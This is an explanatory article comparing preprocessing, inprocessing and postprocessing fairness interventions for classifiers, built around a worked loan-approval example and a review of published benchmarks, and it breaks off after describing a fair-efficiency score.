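# Preprocessing, inprocessing and postprocessing fairness interventions compared under identical conditions

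## What does it mean to enforce fairness before, during or after training?

A fairness intervention is a change to a machine-learning system that narrows the differences between groups of people, such as women and men, in the decisions they receive. Most of the research concerns binary classification, in which a program called a classifier learns from past cases to answer a yes-or-no question about new ones, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Developers can intervene at three stages. Preprocessing changes the weights, features or labels in the training data before an ordinary model learns from it. Inprocessing changes the training procedure so that it produces a fairer model. Postprocessing changes how the trained model's outputs become decisions, without changing the model.

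Research on fairness interventions is extensive but concentrated on inprocessing. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on tabular data, of which 212 used inprocessing, 123 preprocessing and only 56 postprocessing, with 70 in more than one category. Head-to-head tests are much scarcer, a shortage that Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) criticized in *Through the Data Management Lens* before running their own. Their results conflict, most sharply over postprocessing. One large study ranked it last of the three stages, whereas Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that it matched or beat every other method they were able to run.

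### One lender, three places to intervene

For example, a bank might use records of past applicants to decide on loans. Each record contains features X, such as income and existing debts; a sensitive attribute S, which defines the groups to compare; and a label Y, which is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. The bank fits an ordinary learning algorithm, the base model, to these records. This could be logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, or gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. If the bank trains for accuracy alone, the result is an unconstrained model.

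The model gives each new applicant a score R, its estimate of the probability of repayment. The bank turns the score into a hard decision Ŷ using a threshold t, lending (Ŷ = 1) if R > t and refusing (Ŷ = 0) otherwise. The hard decision carries less information than the score. At a threshold of 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both get loans, and the decisions alone do not show which applicant was closer to the threshold. For that reason, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, expected postprocessing to lose less when it starts from scores than from hard decisions.

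Suppose a bank's unconstrained model approves far fewer people in one group than in another. With preprocessing, the bank might give extra weight to past borrowers from the disadvantaged group who repaid, then train as usual. With inprocessing, it would add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the gap. With postprocessing, it would keep the model's scores and set a lower approval threshold for the disadvantaged group.

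The three approaches have different requirements. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that preprocessing works with any model used afterwards, and that only inprocessing can optimise fairness during training, provided the developer can change the objective. Postprocessing needs only the model's predictions and each person's group, so a bank can apply it to a model it bought from someone else. However, the bank must know the applicant's group when it makes the decision, and must openly apply different standards to different groups.

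### Measuring the gap

The bank also has to say which gap it wants to close. Three measures dominate the comparisons. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would in fact repay. It asks for equal true positive rates, meaning that the same share of qualified applicants gets a loan in each group:

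P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

Equalized odds, also called error rate parity, keeps that condition and adds equal false positive rates, so that the same share of unqualified applicants gets a loan too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds under those names in 2016.

A small example shows how the measures differ. Group A has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the model accepts 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants. Group B also has 100 applicants, 20 of them qualified, and the model accepts 12 qualified and 8 unqualified applicants.

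| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 8/80 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 80/100 = 0.80 | 84/100 = 0.84 | 0.04 |

The fairness violation is the size of the remaining gap, which is 0.30 for demographic parity and 0.20 for equal opportunity. Equalized odds involves two gaps, and Cruz and Hardt use the larger, which is 0.20 here. They require this violation to be no more than a tolerance r. The groups must match exactly if r = 0, but the bank's model already passes at r = 0.20.

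The model classifies 164 of 200 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 0.82. It is slightly more accurate on group B, yet it rejects qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from the other group. Accuracy by group is therefore a poor guide to which group the errors harm more. Islam and colleagues give the real example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It was 67% accurate for Black defendants and 69% accurate for white defendants, yet it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk about twice as often.

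Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close another. If the bank brought group B to group A's rates, accepting 80% of the qualified and 20% of the rest, equalized odds would hold exactly, but group B's overall acceptance rate would still be only 0.32, compared with 0.50 for group A. Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is the wrong target in such cases. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched, and it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Its advantage is that it doesn't use the labels. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, consider it especially relevant where reliable outcome data are hard to get, since the other two measures are only as reliable as the record of who was qualified.

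### Leaving out the sensitive attribute

Hiding the sensitive attribute from the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, mostly fails because other features carry much of the same information. Caton and Haas list postcode as a stand-in, or proxy, for race, and working hours as one for gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on credit models, adopts a distinction between simple proxies, which are single features linked to the protected characteristic, and complex proxies, which are sets of features linked to it only in combination. A bank that deletes proxy columns one at a time can miss the complex ones.

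Ceccon and colleagues trained logistic regression models without the sensitive attribute and measured the remaining gap in true positive rates between groups. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict high income, the gap was 0.08 between men and women and 0.36 between married and unmarried people. On the COMPAS data, it was 0.17 between white and Black defendants. They also trained a second classifier to predict the attribute from the other features, and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Adult, it scored 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status.

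On COMPAS, however, it reached only 0.69 for race, so strong proxies are unlikely to fully explain the gap there. Different base rates probably matter too, since 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants in that data had no recorded reoffence. When a smaller share of a group has the good outcome, even the members who do have it tend to get lower scores, so a smaller share of them meets a threshold applied to every group.

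Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They compared several lending rules, including a single threshold for every race. That rule left most of the disparity in place, and Black applicants who would not have defaulted still had a markedly harder time qualifying than white ones. The lender kept 99.3% of the highest profit it could make with separate thresholds chosen for profit alone.

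In a simulation on synthetic loan data, however, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that dropping the attribute outperformed explicit fairness interventions. The paper notes that the attribute may be more weakly linked to legitimate features in its synthetic data than in real records, and the measurements on Adult suggest that it is. A model with good proxies can even favour the disadvantaged group without data on who belongs to it. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes an inprocessing method that ended up applying different thresholds to different groups although it had no access to the attribute.

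### Why a smaller gap usually costs accuracy

An unconstrained model with a threshold of 0.5 already accepts everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above one half. To raise group B's true positive rate, the bank has to accept applicants with lower scores, who are predicted to default. Suppose one in four of the next highest-scoring applicants is qualified. Group B needs 4 more qualified acceptances to reach group A's rate of 0.80, so the bank must accept 16 more people, 12 of whom will not repay. This closes the gap in true positive rates, but it adds 4 correct decisions and loses 12, so accuracy falls from 164 correct in 200 to 156, or from 0.82 to 0.78. Raising group A's threshold instead would also reduce accuracy, since the bank would reject people who are more likely than not to repay.

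Demographic parity can reduce accuracy even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each group, and a perfect model would accept 50 in group A and 20 in group B. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to refuse 30 qualified people in A, accept 30 unqualified people in B, or divide the 30 errors between the groups, so accuracy cannot exceed 0.85. Equal opportunity and equalized odds do not limit accuracy in this way, because a perfect model satisfies both. The accuracy lost by enforcing them comes from the model's uncertainty and shrinks as prediction improves.

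In the credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues estimated how much of its maximum profit a lender would keep under three fairness measures. They assumed that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so a bad loan costs it about four and a half times what a good one earns. With thresholds adjusted for each group, the lender would keep 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender can no longer exploit the score's better accuracy among white applicants and must classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. These figures come from one dataset and an assumed cost of default, so the order of the measures is more informative than the exact percentages.

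Enforcing fairness usually lowers accuracy, but not always. If an unconstrained model fits its data badly, accuracy and fairness can both improve, and Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods beat unconstrained gradient boosting on test accuracy. Accuracy is also measured against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, a measured loss of accuracy may not be real.

### Reading a Pareto frontier

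A bank can close a gap partly or fully, so a method typically yields a range of models. Researchers comparing methods plot each model as a point, with fairness violation on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, so the top left is best. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines the Pareto frontier as the set of achievable pairs of accuracy and disparity that no other classifier dominates.

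Lowering the bank's bar for group B traces out such a curve. The unconstrained model has an equal opportunity violation of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.82. Accepting 8 of the extra 16 people reduces the violation to 0.10 and the accuracy to 0.80, and accepting all 16 reduces them to zero and 0.78. None of these points dominates another, so the choice depends on how much accuracy the bank will give up for a smaller gap. With real scores the line would bend, because the applicants nearest the bar are almost as likely to repay as not. Accepting them first would reduce the violation with little loss of accuracy, but later reductions would lose much more.

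Suppose a vendor offers the bank an inprocessing method with an accuracy of 0.81 and a violation of 0.15. The bank could have reached the same point by accepting just 4 extra people, one of them qualified. The vendor's model appears more accurate than the bank's, which is at 0.80, only because it leaves more of the gap open. To tell whether one method is better than another, a reader has to compare their accuracies at the same violation, along a vertical line through the plot.

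In theory there is a limit that no stage can pass. Wilms and Heitz proved that, for fairness measures that compare a single average per group, such as the acceptance rate or the true positive rate, the rules on the frontier are group-specific thresholds on each person's true probability of success. Where the frontier lies depends on the population, on what the decision-maker and the people affected stand to gain or lose, and on the fairness measure. It does not depend on whether developers intervened before, during or after training. (Equalized odds constrains two rates at once and falls outside the theorem.)

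But the true probabilities are unknown. Real methods work from finite data and imperfect scores, and each may fall short of the limit by a different amount. The comparisons are meant to measure these shortfalls and show whether, at equal fairness violation, the stage of the intervention affects how much accuracy the classifier keeps.

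## How do the methods compared at each stage work?

Nine methods, or close variants of them, recur across the comparisons. Methods at the same stage can differ in what they change, which fairness measures they can target, and whether a developer can adjust their strength.

| Stage | Method | What it does | Measures it can target | Adjustable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Reweighing | Weights training examples by group and label | Demographic parity | No |
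| Preprocessing | Disparate impact remover | Shifts feature values until the groups look alike | Demographic parity | Yes |
| Preprocessing | Learned fair representations | Replaces the features with new ones that hide the group | Demographic parity | Yes |
| Inprocessing | Fairness penalty | Adds the gap to the training objective | Any with a smooth approximation | Yes |
| Inprocessing | Adversarial training | Trains the model against a second one that guesses the group | All three | Yes |
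| Inprocessing | Exponentiated gradient | Retrains the base model repeatedly with changing weights | All three, and others | Yes |
| Postprocessing | Group thresholds | Sets a separate score threshold for each group | All three | Yes |
| Postprocessing | Equalized-odds flipping | Reverses some hard decisions at random | Equalized odds, equal opportunity | Not in its original form |
| Postprocessing | Reject option classification | Reverses decisions close to the threshold | Demographic parity; all three in some software | Yes |

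### Changing the training data

Reweighing gives each training example a weight that depends only on its group s and its label y. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, define the weight as:

W(s, y) = P(s)P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the bank's records, half of the 200 applicants belong to group A and 35% of all applicants are qualified. Qualified members of A would therefore be expected to make up 17.5% of the records, but they make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 17.5 / 25 = 0.7.

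| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Group A, unqualified | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| Group B, qualified | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| Group B, unqualified | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

The weighted share of qualified people is now 0.35 in both groups. The bank then trains its base model as usual, except that a mistake on a qualified member of B counts two and a half times as much as one on a qualified member of A.

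The weights are calculated from the counts, so there is nothing to adjust. The reweighing function in AIF360, an IBM toolkit that supplies the code for many comparisons, needs only a definition of the two groups. The method aims at demographic parity indirectly, by breaking the link between group and label in the data. Islam and colleagues point out that this helps only to the extent that the model's decisions resemble the labels. The features still differ between groups, so a model trained on the weighted data can accept the groups at different rates. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found that reweighing often left a substantial gap.

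Kamiran and Calders also proposed massaging, which changes labels instead of weights. A preliminary model ranks the applicants. The developer then relabels the highest-ranked unqualified members of the disadvantaged group as qualified, and the same number of the lowest-ranked qualified members of the other group as unqualified. The bank would need to change 15 labels in each group, leaving 35 people in each labeled qualified. Choosing people near the decision boundary is meant to limit the loss of accuracy.

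The disparate impact remover alters the features and keeps the labels. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, based it on the observation that group membership can be partly guessed from unequal decisions. Suppose someone guesses that everyone the bank accepted is from group A and everyone it refused is from group B. The guess is wrong for the 50% of A who were refused and the 20% of B who were accepted, an average error of 0.35, compared with 0.5 for blind guessing. If group membership could not be guessed from the features much better than blindly, no model using them could treat the groups very differently.

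Feldman and colleagues made this precise for the "80% rule", a US guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. For example, if no classifier can guess the group from the features with an average error of 0.475 or less, a selection method that accepts 20% of the disadvantaged group cannot breach the guideline.

The method rewrites each feature so that its distribution is the same in every group, while preserving the order of people within each group. If the median income is $50,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B, a full repair might move both medians to $40,000 and adjust every other rank similarly. Developers can adjust the strength of the repair, and a half repair would move the medians to $45,000 and $35,000. But as Islam and colleagues note, the repair treats each feature independently. It can therefore miss complex proxies. For example,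 if debts rise with income in one group and fall with it in the other, the combination of debt and income still reveals group membership after both features have been repaired.

Learned fair representations replace the original columns with new ones. Hort and colleagues trace the approach to a 2013 paper by Zemel and others, which used optimisation to find columns that contain as little information as possible about the sensitive attribute and as much as possible about everything else. These two aims conflict wherever a useful feature is also a proxy, and the weight on each determines how much of the proxy remains. Because the optimisation uses all the features together, it can in principle remove combinations of features that act as proxies, which the disparate impact remover leaves in place. However, the new columns no longer have a plain meaning such as income or debt, and the bank has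 to convert every new applicant's record before the model can use it.

### Changing the training procedure

With a fairness penalty, training minimises:

error(h) + λ × violation(h)

Here h is a candidate model and λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. The three models on the bank's Pareto frontier had errors of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, with equal opportunity violations of 0.20, 0.10 and zero. Their totals are therefore 0.18 + 0.20λ, 0.20 + 0.10λ and 0.22. The unconstrained model has the lowest total if λ is below 0.2, and the model with no violation has the lowest if λ is above 0.2. All three tie at λ = 0.2, so no value of λ gives the middle model alone the lowest total.

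That happens because the bank's frontier is a straight line. On a curved one, intermediate penalties would produce intermediate models. Even then, λ controls how heavily training penalizes unfairness but doesn't limit it, so a developer usually has to train at several values to see what gap each one leaves. Hort and colleagues distinguish penalties from constraints, which set a level of bias that training may not exceed. A constraint of 0.10 would select the middle model directly.

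Most training algorithms improve a model through small changes to its weights. A small change usually leaves every hard decision the same, so the measured gap can't show which changes would reduce it. Methods of both kinds therefore use a smooth substitute for the gap. One that Islam and colleagues tested, by Zafar and others, limits the correlation between the sensitive attribute and each person's distance from the decision boundary. A model can satisfy such a limit and still leave a gap in its actual decisions. Agarwal and colleagues observe that guarantees for methods of this kind typically depend on strong assumptions about the data.

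Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, to detect the gap between groups. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the main model predicts the label, and the adversary predicts the sensitive attribute from the main model's output. If the adversary receives only this output, training pushes towards demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, training pushes towards equalized odds, because the output must then reveal nothing about the group beyond what the label does. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on data from people with a positive label.

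At each step, the adversary's weights change to improve its guesses, while the main model's weights move against the direction

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the main model's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The first term is ordinary training. The middle term, the projection of the first onto ∇L_A, removes the part of the step that could help the adversary. The last term actively makes the adversary's guesses worse, and α controls how strongly.

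Zhang and colleagues illustrated the effect on synthetic data with two inputs: a group indicator r, equal to 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that averaged one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression based its score on 0.7u + 0.7r, which favoured group 1 through both inputs. With the adversary set for demographic parity, the formula became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The method had in effect learned a separate threshold for each group, because a member of group 1 now needed a measurement one unit higher to get the same score, which exactly cancelled the average difference.

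On the Adult census data, the same method equalized the groups' error rates to within about 1%. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model must satisfy the chosen fairness measure if training converges and the adversary is strong enough, but they acknowledge that neural networks mostly violate the proof's assumptions and that convergence is hard to achieve. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021), which studies language data, describes adversarial training as often unstable and only partly effective. A classifier trained separately after debiasing can generally still recover the sensitive attribute. The method also needs a base model whose weights are learned using gradients, so it suits logistic regression and neural networks but not ordinary decision trees.

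Exponentiated gradient, the method that Agarwal and colleagues introduced, works with any base model that accepts weighted examples. It begins with a constrained problem: find the lowest error for which every group's rate is within a tolerance of the overall rate. It then turns this into a series of ordinary training runs:

1. Train the base model on the original data.
2. Measure the gap in its decisions, and raise a charge on whatever violates the tolerance.
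3. Convert the charges into new weights for the training examples, and retrain.
4. Repeat until further changes to the charges or the model would bring almost no gain.

The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the trained models at random for each decision.

Step 3 is easiest to see for demographic parity with two groups of equal size. Normally, accepting an unqualified loan applicant or refusing a qualified one carries a penalty of 1, and correct decisions carry none. Suppose too many members of group A are getting loans, so the algorithm adds 0.2 to the penalty for accepting anyone from A and subtracts 0.2 for anyone from B. For a qualified member of A, the penalty is now 0.2 for accepting and 1 for refusing, and the difference, 0.8, becomes that person's weight. Unqualified members of A get a weight of 1.2. In group B, the weights are 1.2 for the qualified and 0.8 for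 the unqualified. If the adjustment rises above 1, accepting an unqualified member of B has a lower penalty than refusing them, so the algorithm changes that person's training label to positive.

Exponentiated gradient can therefore do what reweighing and massaging do, although surveys classify it under a different stage. Agarwal and colleagues note that a version of their method, when set for equalized odds, could arrive at the same weights as reweighing. Reweighing fixes its weights once, from the labels, whereas exponentiated gradient keeps revising them in response to the model's decisions. This lets it also target equal opportunity and equalized odds, which depend on the model's errors and so can't be measured until there is a model.

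The method handles any fairness measure that can be written as a linear limit on group averages. It can't handle some measures, such as equal repayment rates among accepted applicants, because the model itself determines who is accepted. With two groups, a developer can also try a grid of possible penalties instead of adjusting them repeatedly, and keep the single best model, which avoids randomized decisions. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of fairness methods, warns that the grid-search version can leave a difference between two groups of up to twice the stated bound, because the constraint compares each group with the overall average and one group can be above it while the other is below. With four groups, the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues thought would take too much computation to search.

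### Changing the decisions

Many pairs of group thresholds give equal true positive rates. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues search over the possible common rates and choose the one with the lowest expected loss. This requires only one fixed threshold for each of the two groups. A bank that wants to close only part of the gap in true positive rates can move its thresholds part of the way toward these values.

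Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because lowering a group's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. Each group therefore has a curve of achievable pairs of rates, and the two curves may not cross anywhere useful. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing between two thresholds where necessary. The bank refuses everyone in the group who scores below the lower threshold, accepts everyone above the upper one, and decides at random in between. This can achieve pairs of rates below the group's curve, including the best pair that the other group can match. Their procedure closes the gap between the groups completely. Cruz and Hardt later used a linear program to allow some remaining gap.

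When only hard decisions are available, Hardt and colleagues' method reverses some of them at random, with separate probabilities for accepted and refused people in each group. An optimisation finds the four probabilities that satisfy equalized odds with the fewest expected errors. In the bank's case, it would refuse about 22% of the people it had accepted in group A and accept one in 16 of those it had refused in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.625 and a false positive rate of about 0.156.

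This is a wasteful way to equalize the rates. In group A, the bank refuses about 11 people it would have accepted, nearly 9 of whom would have repaid. In group B, it accepts 5 more people, of whom on average only one in ten is qualified, compared with one in four of the next highest-scoring applicants. Accuracy falls from 0.82 to about 0.77. A comparison that applies postprocessing only to hard decisions therefore tests a much weaker version of it.

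Calibrated equalized odds, a related method by Pleiss and others that many comparisons include, also changes predictions at random, but only in the group that the model treats better. It is designed to keep the scores calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay, and it equalizes only one error rate or a weighted combination of the two.

Reject option classification changes decisions where the model is least certain. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, give the rule for a threshold of 0.5. If a score is within a margin θ of the threshold, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. Decisions outside that band stay the same. A developer can increase θ, which reverses more decisions, until the gap between groups is small enough.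 The method originally targeted demographic parity. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, ran it with three AIF360 settings, which guide it by the gap in acceptance rates, the gap in true positive rates, or the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

Lohia and colleagues point out that group measures are averages, so demographic parity doesn't depend on which individuals in a group get a new decision. The choice greatly affects accuracy, because random flipping is as likely to change the decision for someone with a score of 0.05 as for someone with 0.48.

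The reject option is a restricted form of group thresholds. With θ = 0.1, the bank accepts members of group A above 0.6 and members of group B above 0.4. Exponentiated gradient leads to the same rule in the example with a charge of 0.2. If an applicant from A has probability p of repaying, the expected loss is (1 − p) + 0.2 for accepting and p for refusing, so accepting has the lower expected loss only if p is above 0.6. For group B, the cut-off is 0.4. An inprocessing method and a postprocessing method would thus make identical decisions if the scores were accurate and both could use the applicant's group.

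Exponentiated gradient and the reject option behave differently when the groups differ in size. Exponentiated gradient moves the cut-off further in the smaller group, where changing the acceptance rate by one percentage point affects fewer people and so causes fewer errors. The reject option moves both cut-offs by the same amount, so it will generally lose more accuracy than necessary to close the same gap.

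## How is a comparison under identical conditions built?

A study can attribute a difference between two methods to the stage of intervention only if everything else about them is the same. It has to use the same data cleaning and encoding, training and test split, base model, amount of tuning, and measures of accuracy and fairness for each method. It also needs a rule for ranking the models by accuracy and fairness violation. Studies have used different rules, and the choice can change which method ranks first.

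### What each choice can distort

Many papers also use the word "preprocessing" for ordinary data cleaning and encoding. Researchers often built these steps into the code for their own fairness method, so two methods tested on the same dataset could have been trained on different versions of it. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran the disparate impact remover on two encodings of the same data. One kept all the categories of the sensitive attribute, such as race, and the other reduced them to two, such as white and not white. When the base model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, accuracy was consistently higher with two categories. With most other base models, the encoding didn't affect accuracy. Friedler and colleagues suspect that the remover,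 which repairs the data group by group, preserves more information when each group is large.

The split into training and test data affects measured fairness more than measured accuracy. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, trained each of 40 models ten times, reshuffling the data each time. The standard deviation averaged 0.01 for accuracy, 0.03 for the gap in acceptance rates and 0.04 for the gap in true positive rates. Gaps vary more because they depend on small subgroups. For example, the bank's group B has 20 qualified applicants, so changing one decision moves its true positive rate by 0.05. With a single split, one method can therefore look better than another by chance.

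The base model and its tuning can create a fairness difference even without a fairness method. The models that Biswas and Rajan examined included two random forests (combinations of many decision trees) trained on the same German credit data. One developer tuned the first for recall, the share of good applicants the model approves, and another tuned the second for precision, the share of approved applicants who are good. Biswas and Rajan added up seven measures of bias by sex and got 0.12 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. But a model can maximize recall by approving everyone, and the first model's results are very close to what that would give.

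Unequal tuning budgets also distort results. If a researcher tries 50 settings of one method and only one of another, then reports the best result for each, the first method has 50 chances to look good by luck. In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) tuned the base model once with the fairness method switched off, then reused those settings at every strength of the method where possible. This gives methods similar budgets, but it may disadvantage a method that works best with different settings.

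Some measures favour a method by construction. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, scored four preprocessing methods partly on the altered training data, before training any model. Reweighing scored perfectly on demographic parity because it chooses weights that equalize the groups' rates of positive labels. The disparate impact remover brought no improvement because it does not change the labels. Learned fair representations also scored perfectly on the German credit data, because they turned all 1,000 labels positive. Only measures of a trained model's decisions can show whether these methods work.

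Finally, methods differ in when they need the sensitive attribute, and Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* that a benchmark must account for this. A method that uses the attribute for every new applicant has information that other methods may lack.

### The benchmark of Friedler and colleagues

Friedler and colleagues built one of the earliest benchmarks to control most of these choices. Their software handles data input, data preparation, training and analysis as separate steps and saves the results of each. Every method receives the same prepared data and the same ten random splits, each with two-thirds of the data for training. The software calculates every measure for every method, including measures the method was not designed to improve.

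They used five datasets:

- **Adult:** 32,561 US census records.
- **German credit:** 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks.
- **COMPAS:** 6,167 defendants, used to predict rearrest within two years.
- **COMPAS, violent crime:** 4,010 defendants, used to predict rearrest for a violent crime.
- **Ricci:** 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam that led to a US Supreme Court case.

With a third of the data held back, the Ricci test set has only about 39 people, so its results are especially noisy.

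The study compared ordinary classifiers with four fairness methods: the disparate impact remover, attached to several base models; the prejudice remover, a fairness penalty for logistic regression; the correlation limit by Zafar and others; and Two Naive Bayes. Two Naive Bayes trains a separate simple probability model for each group and adjusts both until the acceptance rates are close. Friedler and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each method and reported versions tuned for accuracy and versions tuned for fairness.

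No method was both fairer and more accurate than the rest on every dataset, and results for a single method varied widely between splits. For fairness by sex on the Adult dataset, the Zafar method perhaps offered the best balance, but its fairness varied so much that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to recommend it. The abstract of the 2019 conference version of *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* reports that the interventions are sensitive to data preparation as well as to the split, and concludes that they may be more brittle than researchers had thought.

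Friedler and colleagues also found that many fairness measures rise and fall together. Measures based on acceptance rates formed one cluster, and most measures based on each group's accuracy or error rates formed another. Overall accuracy varied with the second cluster, so it conflicted mainly with demographic parity, as theory would suggest. They concluded that a few measures, including at least one from each cluster, are enough.

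Their correlation plots cover only two pairs of dataset and method, and later work supports the conclusion only in part. Chen and colleagues found that changes in the acceptance gap and the true positive gap were positively correlated in only 34 of 56 combinations of task and base model. So when one gap shrinks, researchers can't assume that the other has too. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) still criticizes most evaluation frameworks for covering few fairness measures.

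The benchmark by Friedler and colleagues is of little use for ranking the stages because, by Defrance and colleagues' count, it includes one preprocessing method, three inprocessing methods and no postprocessing methods. Friedler and colleagues described postprocessing in their review of the field, but they chose methods for the benchmark partly by whether source code was available.

### Testing models from Kaggle

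Biswas and Rajan studied how fairness methods perform on models that practitioners write. They took 40 highly rated models from Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, eight for each of five datasets. They applied seven methods from AIF360 to each model: two preprocessing, two inprocessing and three postprocessing.

A postprocessing method removed the most bias in 21 of the 40 models, an inprocessing method in 12 and a preprocessing method in 7. The ranking changes if accuracy also counts. Accuracy fell in all 21 models where postprocessing removed the most bias, and in one of them, an income classifier, reject option classification cut it from 0.85 to 0.26. In the 7 models where preprocessing did best, the method was always reweighing, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Biswas and Rajan concluded that preprocessing is preferable in most cases.

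Methods at the same stage also performed very differently. On a ranking from 1 (most bias removed) to 7, reject option classification averaged 2.9, adversarial training 3.0 and reweighing 3.0. Equalized-odds flipping came last at 5.2, so the best and worst methods were both postprocessing. The starting model also mattered, since flipping averaged 2.8 on the ten most biased models and 5.8 on the ten least biased.

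The study did not hold the base model fixed for inprocessing. Reweighing retrains the Kaggle developer's model and postprocessing adjusts its outputs, but the two inprocessing methods in AIF360 replace it with their own models. Any change in accuracy after inprocessing therefore combines the effect of the fairness method with the effect of switching models.

Some of the apparent successes are also trivial. In five of the eight German credit models, adversarial training left no gap in acceptance rates or true positive rates, and accuracy fell by less than six percentage points. But the accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) exactly match those of a model that approves every applicant. Such a model is accurate about 70% of the time because that is the share of good credit risks in this dataset. A ranking has to distinguish it from a useful model.

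### Comparing frontiers

The most informative approach, which Cruz and Hardt used, is to run each method at many strengths and compare the resulting Pareto frontiers. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better at every level of fairness. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how large a gap the bank will accept.

However, this takes many training runs, and methods without an adjustable strength, such as reweighing, contribute only one point for each base model. A frontier joins the best results from many models, so noise tends to raise the frontier of a method with more models, even if the method is no better. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the models on one set of data and measuring them on another.

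### Setting a limit on the violation

A simpler approach is to fix the largest acceptable fairness violation and look for the most accurate model within that limit. Jones and colleagues at the credit-data company Experian did this for 28 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, using the 80% rule for acceptance rates as the limit. They used three real datasets and four synthetic ones, and treated Adult as two tasks, one for sex and one for race.

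Jones and colleagues applied two decision rules. One accepted everyone with a score above 0.5, and the other set the threshold to accept about 20% of people. The most accurate model within the limit differed between the two rules in seven of the eight tasks. On the German credit data, for example, the winner changed from reweighing with boosted trees to a neural network with a fairness penalty. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Jones and colleagues report figures from each winner's most accurate split. Still, two studies that each use only one threshold rule could easily find different winners if their rules differ.

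Meeting the 80% rule usually lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with the best unconstrained model. On *Titanic* survival data, where women were much more likely to survive, it lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 0.16.

Jones and colleagues also proposed a score, fair efficiency, that avoids choosing a threshold or a strength. For any measure m scaled from 0 to 1, such as accuracy or fairness, it averages over every threshold t and every strength λ:

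K(m) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ m(λ, t) dt dλ

The score is the harmonic mean of the averages for performance p and fairness f:

Θ = 2 K(p) K(f) / (K(p) + K(f))

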